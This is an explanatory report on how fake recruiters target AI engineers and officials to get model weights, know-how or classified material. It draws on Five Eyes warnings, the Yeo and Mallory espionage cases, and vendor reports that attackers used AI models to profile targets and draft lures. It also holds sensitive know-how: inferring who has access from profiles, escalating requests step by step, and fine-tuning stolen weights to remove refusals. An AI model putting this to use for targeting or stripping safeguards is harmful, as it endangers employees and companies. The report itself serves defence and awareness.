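# Fake recruiters and the targeting of AI engineers through professional networks

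## What is a fake recruiter approach, and why would it be aimed at AI engineers?

A fake recruiter approach is an attempt to gain information or access by contacting someone with a false offer of a job, contract or consulting work. Spies and criminal hackers both use it, mostly on LinkedIn and similar sites, where people publish their employers, job titles and skills. In June 2026 the security agencies of the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, jointly warned that Chinese military intelligence officers were posing online as recruiters and consultants. *Safeguarding our secrets*, the Government of Canada's edition of the warning, identifies the targets as government and military personnel and "anyone with access to classified or privileged information". Its list of people at risk includes holders of security clearances,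 academics and journalists. The list does not mention AI engineers, although Canada adds that foreign services also recruit in the private sector and want technology of strategic interest.

An invented case shows the two forms the approach can take. An engineer works for a company that sells access to a large AI model. She maintains the model-serving systems, the machines that load the model and answer customers' requests, and her public profile lists this work. A recruiter writes to her and says he has a client who needs a similar system built, and that the work is remote and well paid.

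In the recruitment route, the recruiter leads the target to pass on information, usually for money. For example, a client might pay an engineer a few hundred dollars for an hour-long call about serving large models in general. The client might then ask for a short written report, then for some detail on how her employer splits its model across machines, and then for the names of the people who approve access to the production servers.

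Or suppose the client wants to see how she codes. The recruiter sends a small software project and asks her to run it, fix a bug and send it back by Friday. The project contains malware, and she runs it on the laptop she uses for work. This is the malware route, in which the recruiter gets the target to open a file or run code that gives the attacker access to a computer. North Korean hackers have used this method for years, most famously in the campaign Operation Dream Job.

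One operation can use both. A recruiter who has held three friendly consulting calls is well placed to send a file, and an infected laptop can reveal which colleague to write to next. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) observe in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* that real attackers typically chain several techniques, and that human intelligence, the gathering of secrets through people, can be the opening stage of an attack on a network.

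### Model weights and their value

The most obvious thing to steal from an AI company is the file that holds a model's weights. A large AI model consists of a fixed structure, called its architecture, and an enormous set of numbers, called its weights, which the architecture uses to turn an input into an output. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs are good. Anyone who copies the trained weights can run the model.

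*Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the British defence think tank RUSI, distinguishes open models, whose weights anyone can download, from closed ones, which outsiders can reach only through a controlled interface such as a chat product. Because open weights are already public, only closed models have weights worth stealing.

AI models attract thieves because they cost far more to make than to run. In its study *Securing AI Model Weights*, RAND (2024), a US research organisation, cited training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Those prices are for an earlier generation of models, but a thief still avoids paying for training, data collection and research. The thief does need computers to run the model and details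 of its architecture, which RAND thought an attacker might work out from the weights.

A thief who runs a stolen model privately also escapes the company's monitoring. In an interview, Sella Nevo, who co-wrote the RAND study, pointed out that a company can watch for misuse only while customers go through its own interface (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*). With a little further training, the thief can remove the refusals that the company trained into the model.

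A state might steal a model to compete economically or militarily, and Nevo thought a theft could be worth years of progress. The interviewer objected that newer models would erode that lead. Nevo agreed about competition between countries but not about misuse, because a stolen model that can help someone do something terrible is no safer when a better one is released a few months later. Misuse is also the most obvious motive for a criminal group, which could use the model for fraud and hacking with nobody watching. A company also can't take back a copy once it spreads. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

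### Who can reach the weights

In 2024, according to Nevo, hundreds of people had access to the weights even at the companies that took security most seriously. They included model developers, the engineers who build and run the infrastructure, and interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model. Companies have since grown and tightened their security, so the number may now be higher or lower. Nevo thought it was far too high and illustrated why to Rodriguez and Harris with a calculation. If 50 employees can read the weights in full and a chief executive is 98% sure of each one, the chance that all 50 stay honest is 0.98 to the 50th power, or about 36%, which leaves a nearly two-thirds chance of a leak. Small doubts about each person add up quickly as more people have access. The calculation assumes that the 50 people act independently, and the 98% is only illustrative,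 so the result is not a reliable estimate of the risk at any company.

"Access" can mean very different things, however. Someone with full read access can open the weight files and, in principle, copy them. Many employees need much less. Customers of a closed model use its weights only by sending questions and getting answers, and a company can give its own staff similarly narrow interfaces. Other employees have no permission to touch the weights but hold credentials (passwords, keys, login tokens) for the machines around them, or administer the system that controls access. An attacker may find these employees just as useful as those with full read access.

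Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, once drew a line of this kind in its safety policy, quoted in the post *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*. The policy defined "basic insider risk" as coming from people with no permanent or temporary access to systems that process model weights, and "sophisticated insider risk" as coming from people who had permanent access or could request temporary access. Anthropic promised robust controls against the basic kind at the ASL-3 security level and put the sophisticated kind out of scope. The engineer in the invented case would have counted as a sophisticated risk because she logs in to serving machines every day, even if she was naive about recruiters.

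### Weights and know-how

AI companies hold a second kind of secret, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call "algorithmic insights". These are the techniques and design know-how that make AI systems better or cheaper, such as a new way to clean training data or a trick that makes a model run faster.

The weights of a leading model already took up terabytes of storage in 2024, far too much to leak by talking. Nevo estimated that a person can take in no more than about 100 bits per second, and at that speed a single terabyte would take roughly 2,500 years to pass on. Know-how, by contrast, can fit in a few sentences, and some of the most valuable ideas are among the shortest. Participants in a workshop that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held in May 2025 said that an idea as important as the attention mechanism, the core of nearly all modern language models, could leak through an overheard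 phone call or a chat at a party.

A thief can use stolen weights immediately, while know-how is useful only to someone with the computers, data and engineers to apply it. It can then improve every model that person goes on to build. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. A rival who had learned the method before publication would not have gained a working model, but could have made each of its own models much more usable. The two kinds of secret overlap a little, since someone who holds the weights can sometimes work out part of the know-how behind them.

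The recruitment route therefore threatens know-how more directly than weights. An attacker who wants know-how can get it from the conversation itself. The target may not notice, because researchers are used to discussing methods openly and often cannot tell which details their employer regards as secret. Stealing weights still requires someone to get into a computer system and move a very large file out of it. A recruited engineer could do that herself, or supply the passwords and system details that let someone else do it. The malware route starts inside a computer, where an attacker can look for either kind of secret.

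The workshop's participants worried most about human intelligence gathering, though their ranking is informed opinion rather than a count of incidents. There were only 20 participants, half of whom took part remotely in their own time, and they were judging how to protect know-how in particular.

### How intelligence services recruit a source

Intelligence services had a method for winning over strangers long before professional networking sites existed. *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (Burkett, 2013), an article in the CIA's own journal, describes the cycle that the agency teaches its officers. It begins with spotting, or finding people who could supply what the service wants to know. The officer then assesses whether a person has the necessary access and what might move them to cooperate. In the development stage, the officer builds a relationship and tries out small requests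 before recruiting the person. The officer then trains the source, sets tasks and collects the results until the service hands the source to another officer or ends the relationship.

The approach relies heavily on small requests. Burkett's example of a classic first request is an internal telephone directory, which is not public but hardly feels secret. To explain why this works, he cites the psychologist Robert Cialdini's research on persuasion, which holds that people like to act consistently, so someone who has shared one thing finds it easier to share the next. Favours also help by creating a sense of debt. Burkett adds that officers may say they can hire consultants and pay them generously, which is very close to a fake recruiter's cover.

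Whether threats follow depends on the service. According to Burkett, CIA training discourages coercion because people forced into spying are resentful and do as little as they can. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris about a harsher version, in which the early, harmless-looking favours are later used for blackmail.

A job offer suits this cycle well. The target sends a CV, which does part of the assessing, and an interviewer can ask about duties and systems without seeming nosy. Payment has an innocent explanation from the start. The recruitment step may never take place openly, so an engineer could become a useful source without agreeing to be one. The Government of Canada warns that recruiters may hide whom they work for even from the people they pay, so that those people can plausibly deny knowing.

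The malware route needs much less of this. The attacker has to spot a suitable person and learn enough to make a believable offer, but the trust only has to last until the target opens the file.

Labour has always limited the full cycle, since an officer can cultivate only so many people at once. SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), from a US think tank, argues that AI could hold hundreds of these conversations simultaneously and leave the delicate ones to human officers. The paper describes what American intelligence could do and gives no evidence that a foreign service already does it. But any service would save the same labour, which would make it easier to justify approaching people whose access is uncertain, including engineers well below the senior ranks.

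### The insider model and the intrusion model

Security specialists have two established ways of describing a threat like this. The insider model starts from people who have authorised access and may misuse it, knowingly or not. A company using this model asks who can reach what, who might be under pressure or short of money, whose behaviour has changed, and whether colleagues would report a suspicion. Nevo said that people around a compromised person usually suspect something, so much depends on whether they speak up. The recruitment route readily brings this model to mind. The Record, for example, headlined its coverage of the June 2026 warning *Five Eyes warn Chinese spies are using job sites to recruit insiders*.

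In the intrusion model, an outsider gets into one machine, moves from it to others, gets past whatever protects the valuable data, and copies the data out while trying to stay unnoticed. Specialists often call this sequence a cyber kill chain. Their standard reference for the individual steps is MITRE ATT&CK (from here on, the MITRE catalogue), a public catalogue of techniques seen in real network intrusions. A company that uses this model looks at files, logins and network traffic. It treats the engineer mainly as a way in, through a stolen password or a laptop that ran a malicious program.

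The insider and outsider models each fit part of the invented case, because the engineer is an employee with valid access throughout and the recruiter is always an outsider. RAND places insiders and organised criminal hackers in the same class of attacker because stopping either takes a comparable investment, but it adds that the specific measures overlap only in part. A company that prepares for only one may therefore leave gaps that the other can use.

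## How do professional profiles show an attacker whom to approach?

An attacker posing as a recruiter begins with spotting, which means choosing whom to write to. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA) notes that finding informants used to be a long and meticulous process and that social media have made it much easier. LinkedIn users supply much of the information an attacker needs by listing where they work and what they do there.

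### What a profile gives away

An engineer's employer, team, tools, projects and job title all help indicate which systems they can access. An engineer at an AI company who lists "inference" (running a trained model to answer requests) probably logs in to machines that hold the model's weights. Seniority is also relevant, because long-serving engineers tend to accumulate permissions and may approve other people's.

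Other lines in a profile help the attacker judge whether the engineer will reply and what she will believe. Someone who is looking for work expects messages from strangers. *Covert Connections*, an article from the US Air Force's Air University, recommends that everyone leaving the military receive its warning about LinkedIn. The engineer's location and contacts help the attacker write a believable offer, which can mention a nearby office, a salary that fits the city, or a former colleague.

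None of these facts is secret, and most are weak evidence alone, but together they are much stronger. As an invented example, suppose 5% of a company's staff can access the weights, so the odds for a random employee are 1 to 19. Suppose also that the word "inference" is eight times as common in the profiles of people with access as in everyone else's. For an employee who uses it, the odds rise to 8 to 19, or about 30%. If on-call duty for production systems is five times as common among people with access, the odds for someone who lists both are 40 to 19, or about 68%. This estimate is somewhat too high because people who work on inference are often also on call, so the two lines partly overlap as evidence. But the attacker only needs a rough ranking to decide whom to message first.

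In its edition of the Five Eyes agencies' June 2026 bulletin, the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service warns that a foreign service can combine the unclassified details recruits hand over with more sensitive reporting to form a fuller picture.

### One profile, line by line

The engineer in the invented case could audit her own profile by asking what a stranger would learn from each line.

| Line on her profile | What an attacker can infer | Safer wording |
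|---|---|---|
| "Senior Inference Engineer" at a named AI company | She runs the machines that load the model | "Software engineer" at the same company |
| "Model-serving team, reporting to the head of production infrastructure" | Part of the organisation chart, and a manager's name to drop | "Infrastructure" |
| "Kubernetes, vLLM, Vault" | The programs that manage her machines, serve the model and store passwords; a fake coding test could use all three | "Distributed systems, cloud infrastructure" |
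| "Moved our flagship model to a new cluster, 2026" | She has recently handled the weight files or worked beside people who did | "Led a large infrastructure migration" |
| "On call for production since 2024" | She probably has credentials that work at any hour | Delete |
| "Five years here, mentoring four engineers" | She may approve other people's access | Keep the years, cut the rest |
| "Dublin office" | Her time zone, likely salary and a plausible place to meet | "Ireland" |
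| "Open to work", visible to everyone | She will probably answer a recruiter, and may be unhappy in her job | Turn it off and apply to employers directly |
| A public list of 600 contacts | Whom to approach next, and whose name to mention | Hide the list, although shared contacts stay visible |

A vaguer profile may also bring her fewer real offers, because honest recruiters search for the same words. If she wants them to find her, she could keep her tools listed and cut the lines about on-call duty and the flagship model, which reveal much more about her access than her skill.

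People who are careful about their profiles still can't hide what is public elsewhere, such as papers, conference talks and colleagues' profiles. After the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ) published an investigation into China's pursuit of dissidents abroad, two supposed consultancies offered its reporters work. One wanted help with an analysis of the same subject, according to ICIJ's *Chinese spies are posing as recruiters to target officials and journalists*. The reporters' published work was probably enough to identify them as targets.

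### Searching for people, or letting them apply

An attacker can search profiles and write to the people who look useful, or post a job and wait for résumés. Searching lets the attacker pick anyone, including people who aren't looking for a new job, but shows only what they have made public. People who answer an advertisement are already interested, and their résumés often include a phone number, a fuller account of their duties and the names of referees. The attacker has less control over who applies, but can narrow the field by asking for something like "experience serving models across thousands of GPUs", which only a few companies' employees have.

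The Five Eyes bulletin describes recruitment through job advertisements. According to the New Zealand Security Intelligence Service, Chinese military intelligence officers or their affiliates advertise on sites such as LinkedIn, Indeed and Upwork, then rank the résumés by how likely each applicant is to have access to sensitive information. They then interview applicants, request trial reports and make payments. Beijing called the accusations "entirely fabricated", according to Semafor's *Intelligence alliance warns of China's spy recruiting efforts*.

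The best-documented example is Jun Wei (Dickson) Yeo, a Singaporean who pleaded guilty in July 2020 to acting as an illegal agent of China in the United States. Yeo and the prosecutors agreed on the account of his actions in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Offense*. In 2015, while he was studying for a doctorate, he gave a talk in Beijing, and people who said they represented Chinese think tanks offered him money for political reports. He came to understand that at least four were intelligence operatives.

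Around 2018, an operative told Yeo to create a fake consulting company and post jobs on a job-search website. Yeo gave the company the name of a prominent American consulting firm. He later told investigators that he received more than 400 résumés, 90% of them from US military and government staff with security clearances. He passed the interesting ones to an operative.

Both figures rest on Yeo's word. The statement attributes them to him, but the U.S. Department of Justice's press release about his sentence, *Singaporean National Sentenced to 14 Months in Prison*, gives the 90% as fact. If he was right, the listings brought in more than 360 people with clearances. Even a tenth of that number would have been a good result for a scheme that took only a borrowed name and a few advertisements.

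Yeo also searched a professional networking site for people whose job descriptions suggested valuable access. After he contacted some, the site's algorithm, meant to help people find colleagues, began suggesting other potential targets. He called the algorithm relentless and checked its suggestions almost every day, which he said felt almost like an addiction.

The U.S. Department of Justice describes three Americans who wrote reports for Yeo. He found two of them, a civilian working on the F-35B fighter aircraft and a State Department employee, by searching. The third, an Army officer at the Pentagon, had answered the job listing. These are examples rather than a full count, so we can't tell from them which method works better. But searching gave Yeo only part of what he needed. His handlers advised him to find out whether a target was unhappy at work, short of money or supporting children,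 and he had to learn most of that in conversation. Both people he found by searching told him about money troubles.

In November 2019 Yeo flew to the United States to ask the Army officer for classified information, but law enforcement stopped him at the airport and later arrested him. The recruits described in the statement all worked for the government or the military, but at one meeting an operative had asked Yeo for non-public information on artificial intelligence, the Commerce Department and the trade war.

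### Shared contacts and borrowed identities

A stranger's request looks safer when the site shows a mutual contact, because the target may assume that the contact has already checked this person, even though the contact may only have clicked "accept". The psychologist Robert Cialdini uses the term "social proof" for the general tendency to look at what others have done when unsure what to do.

An attacker can therefore begin with people who accept almost anyone, then move on to people closer to the target. In the invented case, the recruiter might first connect with the company's hiring staff, then with engineers on other teams. By the time he writes to the engineer who runs the serving machines, she sees a dozen shared connections. Yeo's experience shows how one contact leads to more suggested contacts, but it does not measure how much a shared contact raises the chance of a reply.

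An attacker who hijacks a real recruiter's account gets the recruiter's contacts and work history. *Beware of Contacts through LinkedIn*, published in January 2025 by Japan's computer emergency response centre, JPCERT/CC, describes how the North Korean group Lazarus did this in Operation Dream Job. The hackers took over the accounts of human resources staff at defence contractors and used them to send job-related messages to employees of the organisations they wanted to break into. JPCERT/CC warned that targets might not suspect these accounts because they were genuine. In another campaign, hackers took over the account of an employee at a Japanese cryptocurrency exchange and used it to contact financial institutions and developers in Japan and abroad.

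The owner of a hijacked account may notice, and the account may not suit the attacker's story. An attacker can instead invent many profiles at once and design each to fit, but these start without a history. Ordinary job scammers use both hijacked and invented profiles. TechSpot's *This guy has spent two years hunting fake job listings on LinkedIn* (2026) describes a batch of profiles under the name Linda Anthony. They had the same photograph and similar jobs, but one placed her in Georgia and another in California. Other scammers took over verified accounts that their owners had stopped using and rewrote the work history. One such account belonged to a dentist in Chile but listed its owner as an employee of a Colorado recruiting firm. A verification badge shows that the owner once proved their identity, but someone else may now control the account.

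A borrowed identity can also be a poor match for the attacker's behavior. In *A backdoor in a LinkedIn job offer*, Imankulov (2026) describes a recruiter who sent him a software project containing malware. The profile showed a well-known arts journalist with no technical background, but the recruiter was soon debating versions of a programming tool with him. The project's entire history was under the name of another real person, a developer who told Imankulov that he had never worked for the company. It is unclear whether the attacker hijacked the journalist's account or copied her details.

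### What attackers do with language models

Tailoring a job offer to a person takes research, and attackers now use language models for some of it. AI companies can see what people type into their products, so their reports are good evidence that attackers do this, but the companies see much less of what happens afterwards.

The February edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that UNC2970, a North Korean group that often impersonates corporate recruiters, used Google's Gemini model to profile valuable targets. The group looked up major cybersecurity and defence companies and mapped particular technical jobs and their salaries. With that information, a fake recruiter can offer a salary that is tempting but believable. The same research would work on AI companies, though Google does not report that the group researched any. APT42, a group backed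 by the Iranian government, gave Gemini a target's biography and asked for a persona or scenario that would get a response.

Attackers also use models to piece together scattered facts. The May edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes users who asked models for the hierarchies of particular departments at large companies and for those companies' outside partners. One user tried to identify the exact computer a target used and asked for photographs of the target using it. Attackers can also build profiles from stolen data. ASIS International's *Cyber Crime at Scale* reports that a member of a Russian-speaking forum used Claude to turn people's browsing records into profiles with ranked lists of their interests.

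OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a small group of ChatGPT users, probably in China, who drafted emails from a firm called Nimbus Hub Consulting that offered paid consultations to US state officials and policy analysts. One user uploaded screenshots of an American's LinkedIn profile and told the model to use them to personalise the email. The group also asked which websites job seekers in American finance and economics use.

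Much of the evidence on invented personas concerns fake applicants, such as North Koreans who seek remote jobs under false names, but fake recruiters need much the same materials. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) described operators who produced tailored résumés in bulk. Microsoft's *AI as tradecraft* (2026) found that North Korean groups studied job postings to learn a role's skills, duties and vocabulary. One group, Jasper Sleet, used AI to list suitable names and make polished portraits, and another, Coral Sleet, used AI agents to create fake company websites.

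Well-tailored job offers reach people who work on AI. In *That "Confidential VP Role" in Your LinkedIn Inbox*, Trent (2026) describes a message offering him a vice-president's post in AI security that matched his public career. The sender claimed to recruit for the South Korean firm LG CNS, but Trent concluded that the job was probably not real. Nothing in his account links the sender to a state, and we can't tell from the quality of the message whether an AI model wrote it.

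The evidence that AI makes these approaches more successful is much weaker. In February 2026, Google reported "productivity gains" but did not quantify them, and it had not seen state-backed groups achieve breakthrough capabilities. OpenAI could not determine whether the Nimbus Hub emails were ever sent, and saw no sign of replies. Neither company gave a measure of uplift, which Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) defines as how much more harm an attacker causes with AI than without it. Anthropic judges uplift by speed, scale and depth. It describes a Russian espionage group that used Claude to gather public information and build lists of phishing targets, within a largely automated operation aimed at more than 20 organisations. That is good evidence of greater speed and scale in hacking, but it doesn't show that the people on the lists were better chosen or more likely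 to respond.

Semafor reported concern that Beijing is using AI to flood recruitment sites with deceptive offers, but the Five Eyes bulletin does not mention AI. Microsoft and Anthropic found that humans still largely decide whom to target. Anthropic adds that automation makes operations cheaper, so targets that were once marginal become worth pursuing.

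## How does a fake job lead a person into passing on secrets?

Once a recruiter has picked someone, they proceed in small steps, each only slightly more demanding than the last. The Five Eyes agencies listed five steps in their bulletin of 3 June 2026, which The Record called the partnership's first joint bulletin of its kind: first contact, an interview, a trial report, requests for more privileged material, and payment. The agencies describe what recruiters do but say much less about why people go along with it, so any explanation of that is partly inference.

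### From first contact to payment

According to the Government of Canada's edition of the bulletin, first contact usually comes through an advertisement for a foreign policy or defence analyst. The recruiter claims to represent a consultancy or think tank outside China. Some advertisements nearly reveal their purpose. Nextgov/FCW's *Now accepting applications — for classified intel* (2026) describes a suspicious firm, Davis Ryan Consulting, that wanted an analyst with the "ability to obtain a U.S. security clearance", although an honest defence contractor might ask for the same thing. Because a target has applied for the job, she is focused on getting it and has less reason to wonder why a firm wants her.

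Some recruiters skip the interview, and the rest hold it online. The recruiter hides his identity and may ask about the applicant's government contacts or, if the applicant is in the military, about their unit's activities, home base or ship. In an interview these questions sound like a check on qualifications, and an applicant who wants to seem well connected may say more than the questions require.

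The recruiter then asks for a trial report on something like trade, defence in the Indo-Pacific or China's relations with another country. The applicant can write it from newspapers and feel, often rightly, that she has done nothing wrong. But the recruiter learns from it whether she knows more than newspapers report, and she has started to think of herself as the client's analyst. The trial report serves the same purpose as the telephone directory in Burkett's account of CIA recruitment.

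The recruiter then explains that the client needs more privileged information for further reports. Because the target never meets this client, the recruiter can present each demand as someone else's and even apologise for it. The target is likely to compare the new request with her last report instead of with the rules she agreed to at work, so the difference looks small. At some point the recruiter also moves the conversation to an encrypted messaging app, which he presents as more secure. According to Canada's own advice, published with the bulletin, this happens as early as possible. Many honest recruiters change apps too, but the move takes the conversation away from the job site, where suspicious activity might have been detected, and makes secrecy feel like a normal part of the work.

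Recruiters pay between a few hundred and several thousand dollars per report, and offer more for more sensitive material. The money may come through PayPal, Wise, Western Union or cryptocurrency, often from the account of someone the target has never dealt with. The agencies list payment last, but because it comes with each report, it can influence the target's judgement well before anyone asks for a secret. She may come to depend on the income and would find the earlier payments awkward to explain to her employer.

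A large fee is a weak warning sign by itself. Nextgov/FCW reports that in 2024 the US Army warned its personnel about "disproportionate" offers, such as $1,000 for a two-page paper, but some genuine consultants charge that much. The reason the fee rises is more revealing. Honest clients pay more for longer or better work, so a client who offers twice as much for the same two pages if they contain something non-public is paying for the secret.

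### Two people who became suspicious

Fake recruiters don't always follow the steps in the order the agencies describe. In late 2025 a man calling himself Keven Lee, from a firm called Foresight and Strategy, contacted a former senior State Department official who had worked in national security. According to Nextgov/FCW's *Suspected Chinese spies targeted former State official for Venezuela research* (2026), the official had an online job interview. A supposed executive then emailed to ask for a 1,000-word brief on US policy towards Venezuela, based on the official's conversations with State Department colleagues. The request made the official suspicious. It came only weeks before the US operation that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro.

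The recruiter asked for privileged material in the trial report itself. Asking first for a harmless brief on, say, Venezuelan oil exports might have kept the official's trust for longer. A web search for the firm could also have warned an applicant, although a recruiter can easily choose a new name. Researchers at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank, had publicly linked the firm in September 2025 to a network of fake companies that was probably Chinese. At that time, according to Government Executive (2025), the firm was advertising jobs on Craigslist, including one in Colorado Springs, a city surrounded by military bases.

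In the second case, someone emailed a staff member of the US House of Representatives committee on the Chinese Communist Party and offered him $10,000 to discuss US policy or trade. He told his supervisors, who authorised him to keep talking so that they could study the recruiter's methods. FDD's *Chinese Virtual Espionage Operation Targeted Congressional Staffer* (2026) names the supposed Hong Kong firm as Nimbus Hub Strategic Consulting. The ChatGPT-drafted emails that OpenAI described used almost the same name, so at least one offer of that kind probably did go out.

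Both people had worked on national security or China policy, and we know about them because they spoke up. We can learn little from their cases about how often less wary people say yes.

### From a LinkedIn message to a prison sentence

Kevin Mallory said yes to a fake recruiter. He had spent 20 years in US intelligence, part of that time as a CIA case officer, recruiting and running sources. By 2017 he was running a consulting business from home and had missed at least two mortgage payments. The fullest account of what followed is the appeals court's opinion in *United States v. Mallory*, available on FindLaw.

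In February 2017 a man who presented himself as a Chinese business recruiter contacted Mallory on LinkedIn about possible consulting work. He put Mallory in touch with Michael Yang, who supposedly worked for a think tank. During a video call on 21 February, Mallory noted that Yang was interested in THAAD, an American missile defence system. In March Mallory flew to Shanghai, where he emailed Yang three unclassified documents as "examples". One was a list of military intelligence acronyms, and another carried the CIA's seal. A former director of operations at the Defense Intelligence Agency, where Mallory had also worked, said a potential source might do this to show a suspected intelligence officer that he had access to something valuable.

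Mallory told the FBI that he also wrote two short, unclassified papers on US policy, using public sources and his own knowledge. Green (2017), the FBI agent who investigated Mallory, recorded in *Criminal Complaint* that he received $10,000 in cash in March and $15,000 in April, based on his daily consulting rate plus some expenses. On the April trip, Yang gave him a phone altered to send encrypted messages and taught him to use it. Customs officers in Chicago then found $16,500 in cash in his luggage, although he had declared carrying no more than $10,000.

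A few days later Mallory took nine documents to a FedEx store, had a clerk scan them onto a memory card and paid to have the paper copies shredded. Government witnesses later testified that all nine contained classified information. He sent Yang the first two, beginning on 1 May, less than three months after the LinkedIn message. Yang pressed for more, but Mallory wanted another payment first. "Your object is to gain information, and my object is to be paid for," he wrote to Yang on 5 May.

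During the same weeks, Mallory was trying to report Yang to the CIA. By his own account, he had asked former colleagues for a contact in March. He got a meeting only after he asked again in April, after customs had searched him. In May he met a CIA investigator and then FBI agents, and showed the agents the phone. He denied sending any classified documents. He believed the phone deleted old messages, and was visibly surprised when some appeared on the screen.

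A jury found him guilty on all four counts in June 2018. According to the Justice Department's *Former CIA Officer Sentenced to Prison for Espionage*, the judge then acquitted him of delivering and attempting to deliver defence information because prosecutors had brought those charges in the wrong court district. The convictions for conspiracy and lying to the FBI stood, and he received 20 years in prison. The appeals court upheld the verdict in July 2022.

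Mallory's case roughly matches the path described in the bulletin, with a video interview, harmless papers, an encrypted phone and payments. But his case is a poor guide to how an untrained person would react. He told the FBI that his training had made it easy to recognise Yang's methods.

### When the target starts to know

A target may discover separately, and in either order, that the client wants something she shouldn't share and that the client works for a foreign state. The former State Department official saw that the request was improper but never worked out independently that the firm was linked to China. David Cattler, who used to run the US agency that vets people for security clearances, told Nextgov/FCW that a request relying on non-public conversations or privileged access is a warning sign. A target can spot this sign without knowing anything about the client.

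Mallory told investigators that he realised during the March meetings in Shanghai that Yang and Yang's supervisor were intelligence officers. His precautions suggest that he suspected it sooner. Before that first trip, he asked Yang to get him a phone and put it in a sealed and initialled envelope inside another envelope, so that he could see whether anyone had tampered with it. Courthouse News reported that he argued at his trial that he had taken Yang for a headhunter and grew suspicious only when Yang asked about future US policy and whether Mallory could get a job in the Trump administration. Even by that account, he knew or strongly suspected the truth before he sent anything classified.

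Under the American espionage statute used against Mallory, a person must act with "intent or reason to believe" that the information will harm the United States or help a foreign country. The judge told the jury that a defendant has reason to believe this if he knows facts from which he concluded it, or reasonably should have. A recruit who deliberately avoids asking who the client is may therefore still meet that part of the test. But the judge also required the jury to find that Mallory acted willfully, meaning that he intended to do something the law forbids, and this requirement protects a recruit who has truly been fooled.

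A target probably realizes only gradually that the job is fake. She might notice an odd payment, accept an explanation, and then notice that the questions have changed. Each new sign makes it harder to believe the work is innocent, but the reports she has already sold give her more reason to want to believe it. Recruiters who never reveal whom they work for make this self-deception easier.

### The 13 seized websites

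On 10 June 2026, a week after the bulletin, US authorities seized 13 internet domains. Citing the FBI's affidavit, the Justice Department said conspirators had since November 2023 been creating fake consulting websites with names such as Centrik Global Consulting and Gulf Peace Foundation. The conspirators advertised for a "Senior Analyst" or an "International Affairs Consultant" on Upwork, Expertia AI, Hubstaff Talent, Wellfound and Post Job Free, so anyone watching only for strange messages on LinkedIn would have missed the ads.

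The people behind the sites used invented personas, AI-generated photographs and stolen identities. They moved conversations to Telegram and other encrypted apps, pressed candidates for "insider" information and paid well for reports. The money came from accounts in invented names, and cryptocurrency helped to hide its source.

They also had recruits sign contracts and confidentiality agreements. The paperwork made the firms look real. Promising to keep a client's affairs confidential may also have given recruits a seemingly respectable reason not to mention the work to their employers or ask colleagues for advice when they needed it most.

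The operators denied that any foreign government was involved. The Justice Department calls them "suspected Chinese agents" in its headline, while an FBI assistant director attributes the sites to China's intelligence services outright in the same announcement. The Chinese embassy in Washington told the South China Morning Post that the alleged espionage threat was "entirely fabricated". Beijing had responded to the Five Eyes bulletin with a similar denial, and Arab News' *Five Eyes security alliance warns of Chinese espionage threat* (2026) notes that Beijing has repeatedly called such claims "pure fabrication and malicious slander". A judge can grant a seizure warrant on probable cause, a much lower standard than the one Mallory's jury applied, so the seizure doesn't prove who was behind the sites. The announcement also omits how many people sold reports and what the reports contained.

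### How investigators link cover companies

A cover company is cheap to create, but whoever creates several tends to reuse resources. FDD (2025) began its study of a network around a Chinese firm called Smiao Intelligence with one company, RiverMerge Strategies, which was advertising on LinkedIn for geopolitical consultants. FDD looked up RiverMerge's website in passive DNS records, historical logs of which website was on which server. From December 2024 to March 2025, the site shared a server with only four others. Three belonged to supposed consulting or recruitment firms called Dustrategy, Tsubasa Insight and Wavemax Innov, and the fourth belonged to Smiao.

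A shared server can be a coincidence, because unrelated businesses often rent space on the same machine. Coincidence is a much less likely explanation when the server has only five sites and all but one are consultancies or headhunters. Four of the five sites also presented the same security certificate, the digital document that identifies a website and allows an encrypted connection. That may be just another result of sharing the server, because a server set up with one certificate will often present it for every site it hosts.

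The companies' choice of email provider is another piece of independent evidence. Four of the five used Chengmail, a small Chinese service. Gmail is too common for its use to mean anything, but few firms that claim to be in Colorado, Tokyo or Singapore would choose Chengmail. Two of the companies later switched to another provider, perhaps to hide the connection.

Other traces pointed to Smiao itself. An error message on Dustrategy's site showed that the site was trying to read a database table called "tp_smiao". RiverMerge had once listed the same phone number as a website affiliated with Smiao. The sites were also sloppy copies of real ones. About 90% of the code of Dustrategy's homepage matched that of Kforce, an American staffing company. Wavemax Innov, which called itself a policy research organisation, had copied the website of a New Jersey roofing company and left a reference to roof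 repairs on its homepage.

RiverMerge was a registered company in Colorado, so an applicant who sensibly checked the state's business register would have found it there. The company was registered about a month after its web address.

All this is strong evidence that one person or group built the sites, but much weaker evidence about who wanted them built. Smiao appears to be a real company that makes websites for other firms, so it might have been working for a client. That client could have been an intelligence service, a private firm that sells information, or a fraudster collecting résumés. FDD calls the network a "likely" intelligence operation because it sought former officials and resembled earlier Chinese operations, including Yeo's collection of résumés. The choice of targets makes a state more likely, but it doesn't show which agency, if any, gave the orders. Shared servers also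 can't show whether anyone passed on a secret. Investigators would need messages, payment records or a cooperating witness for that, and prosecutors had at least some of these against both Yeo and Mallory.

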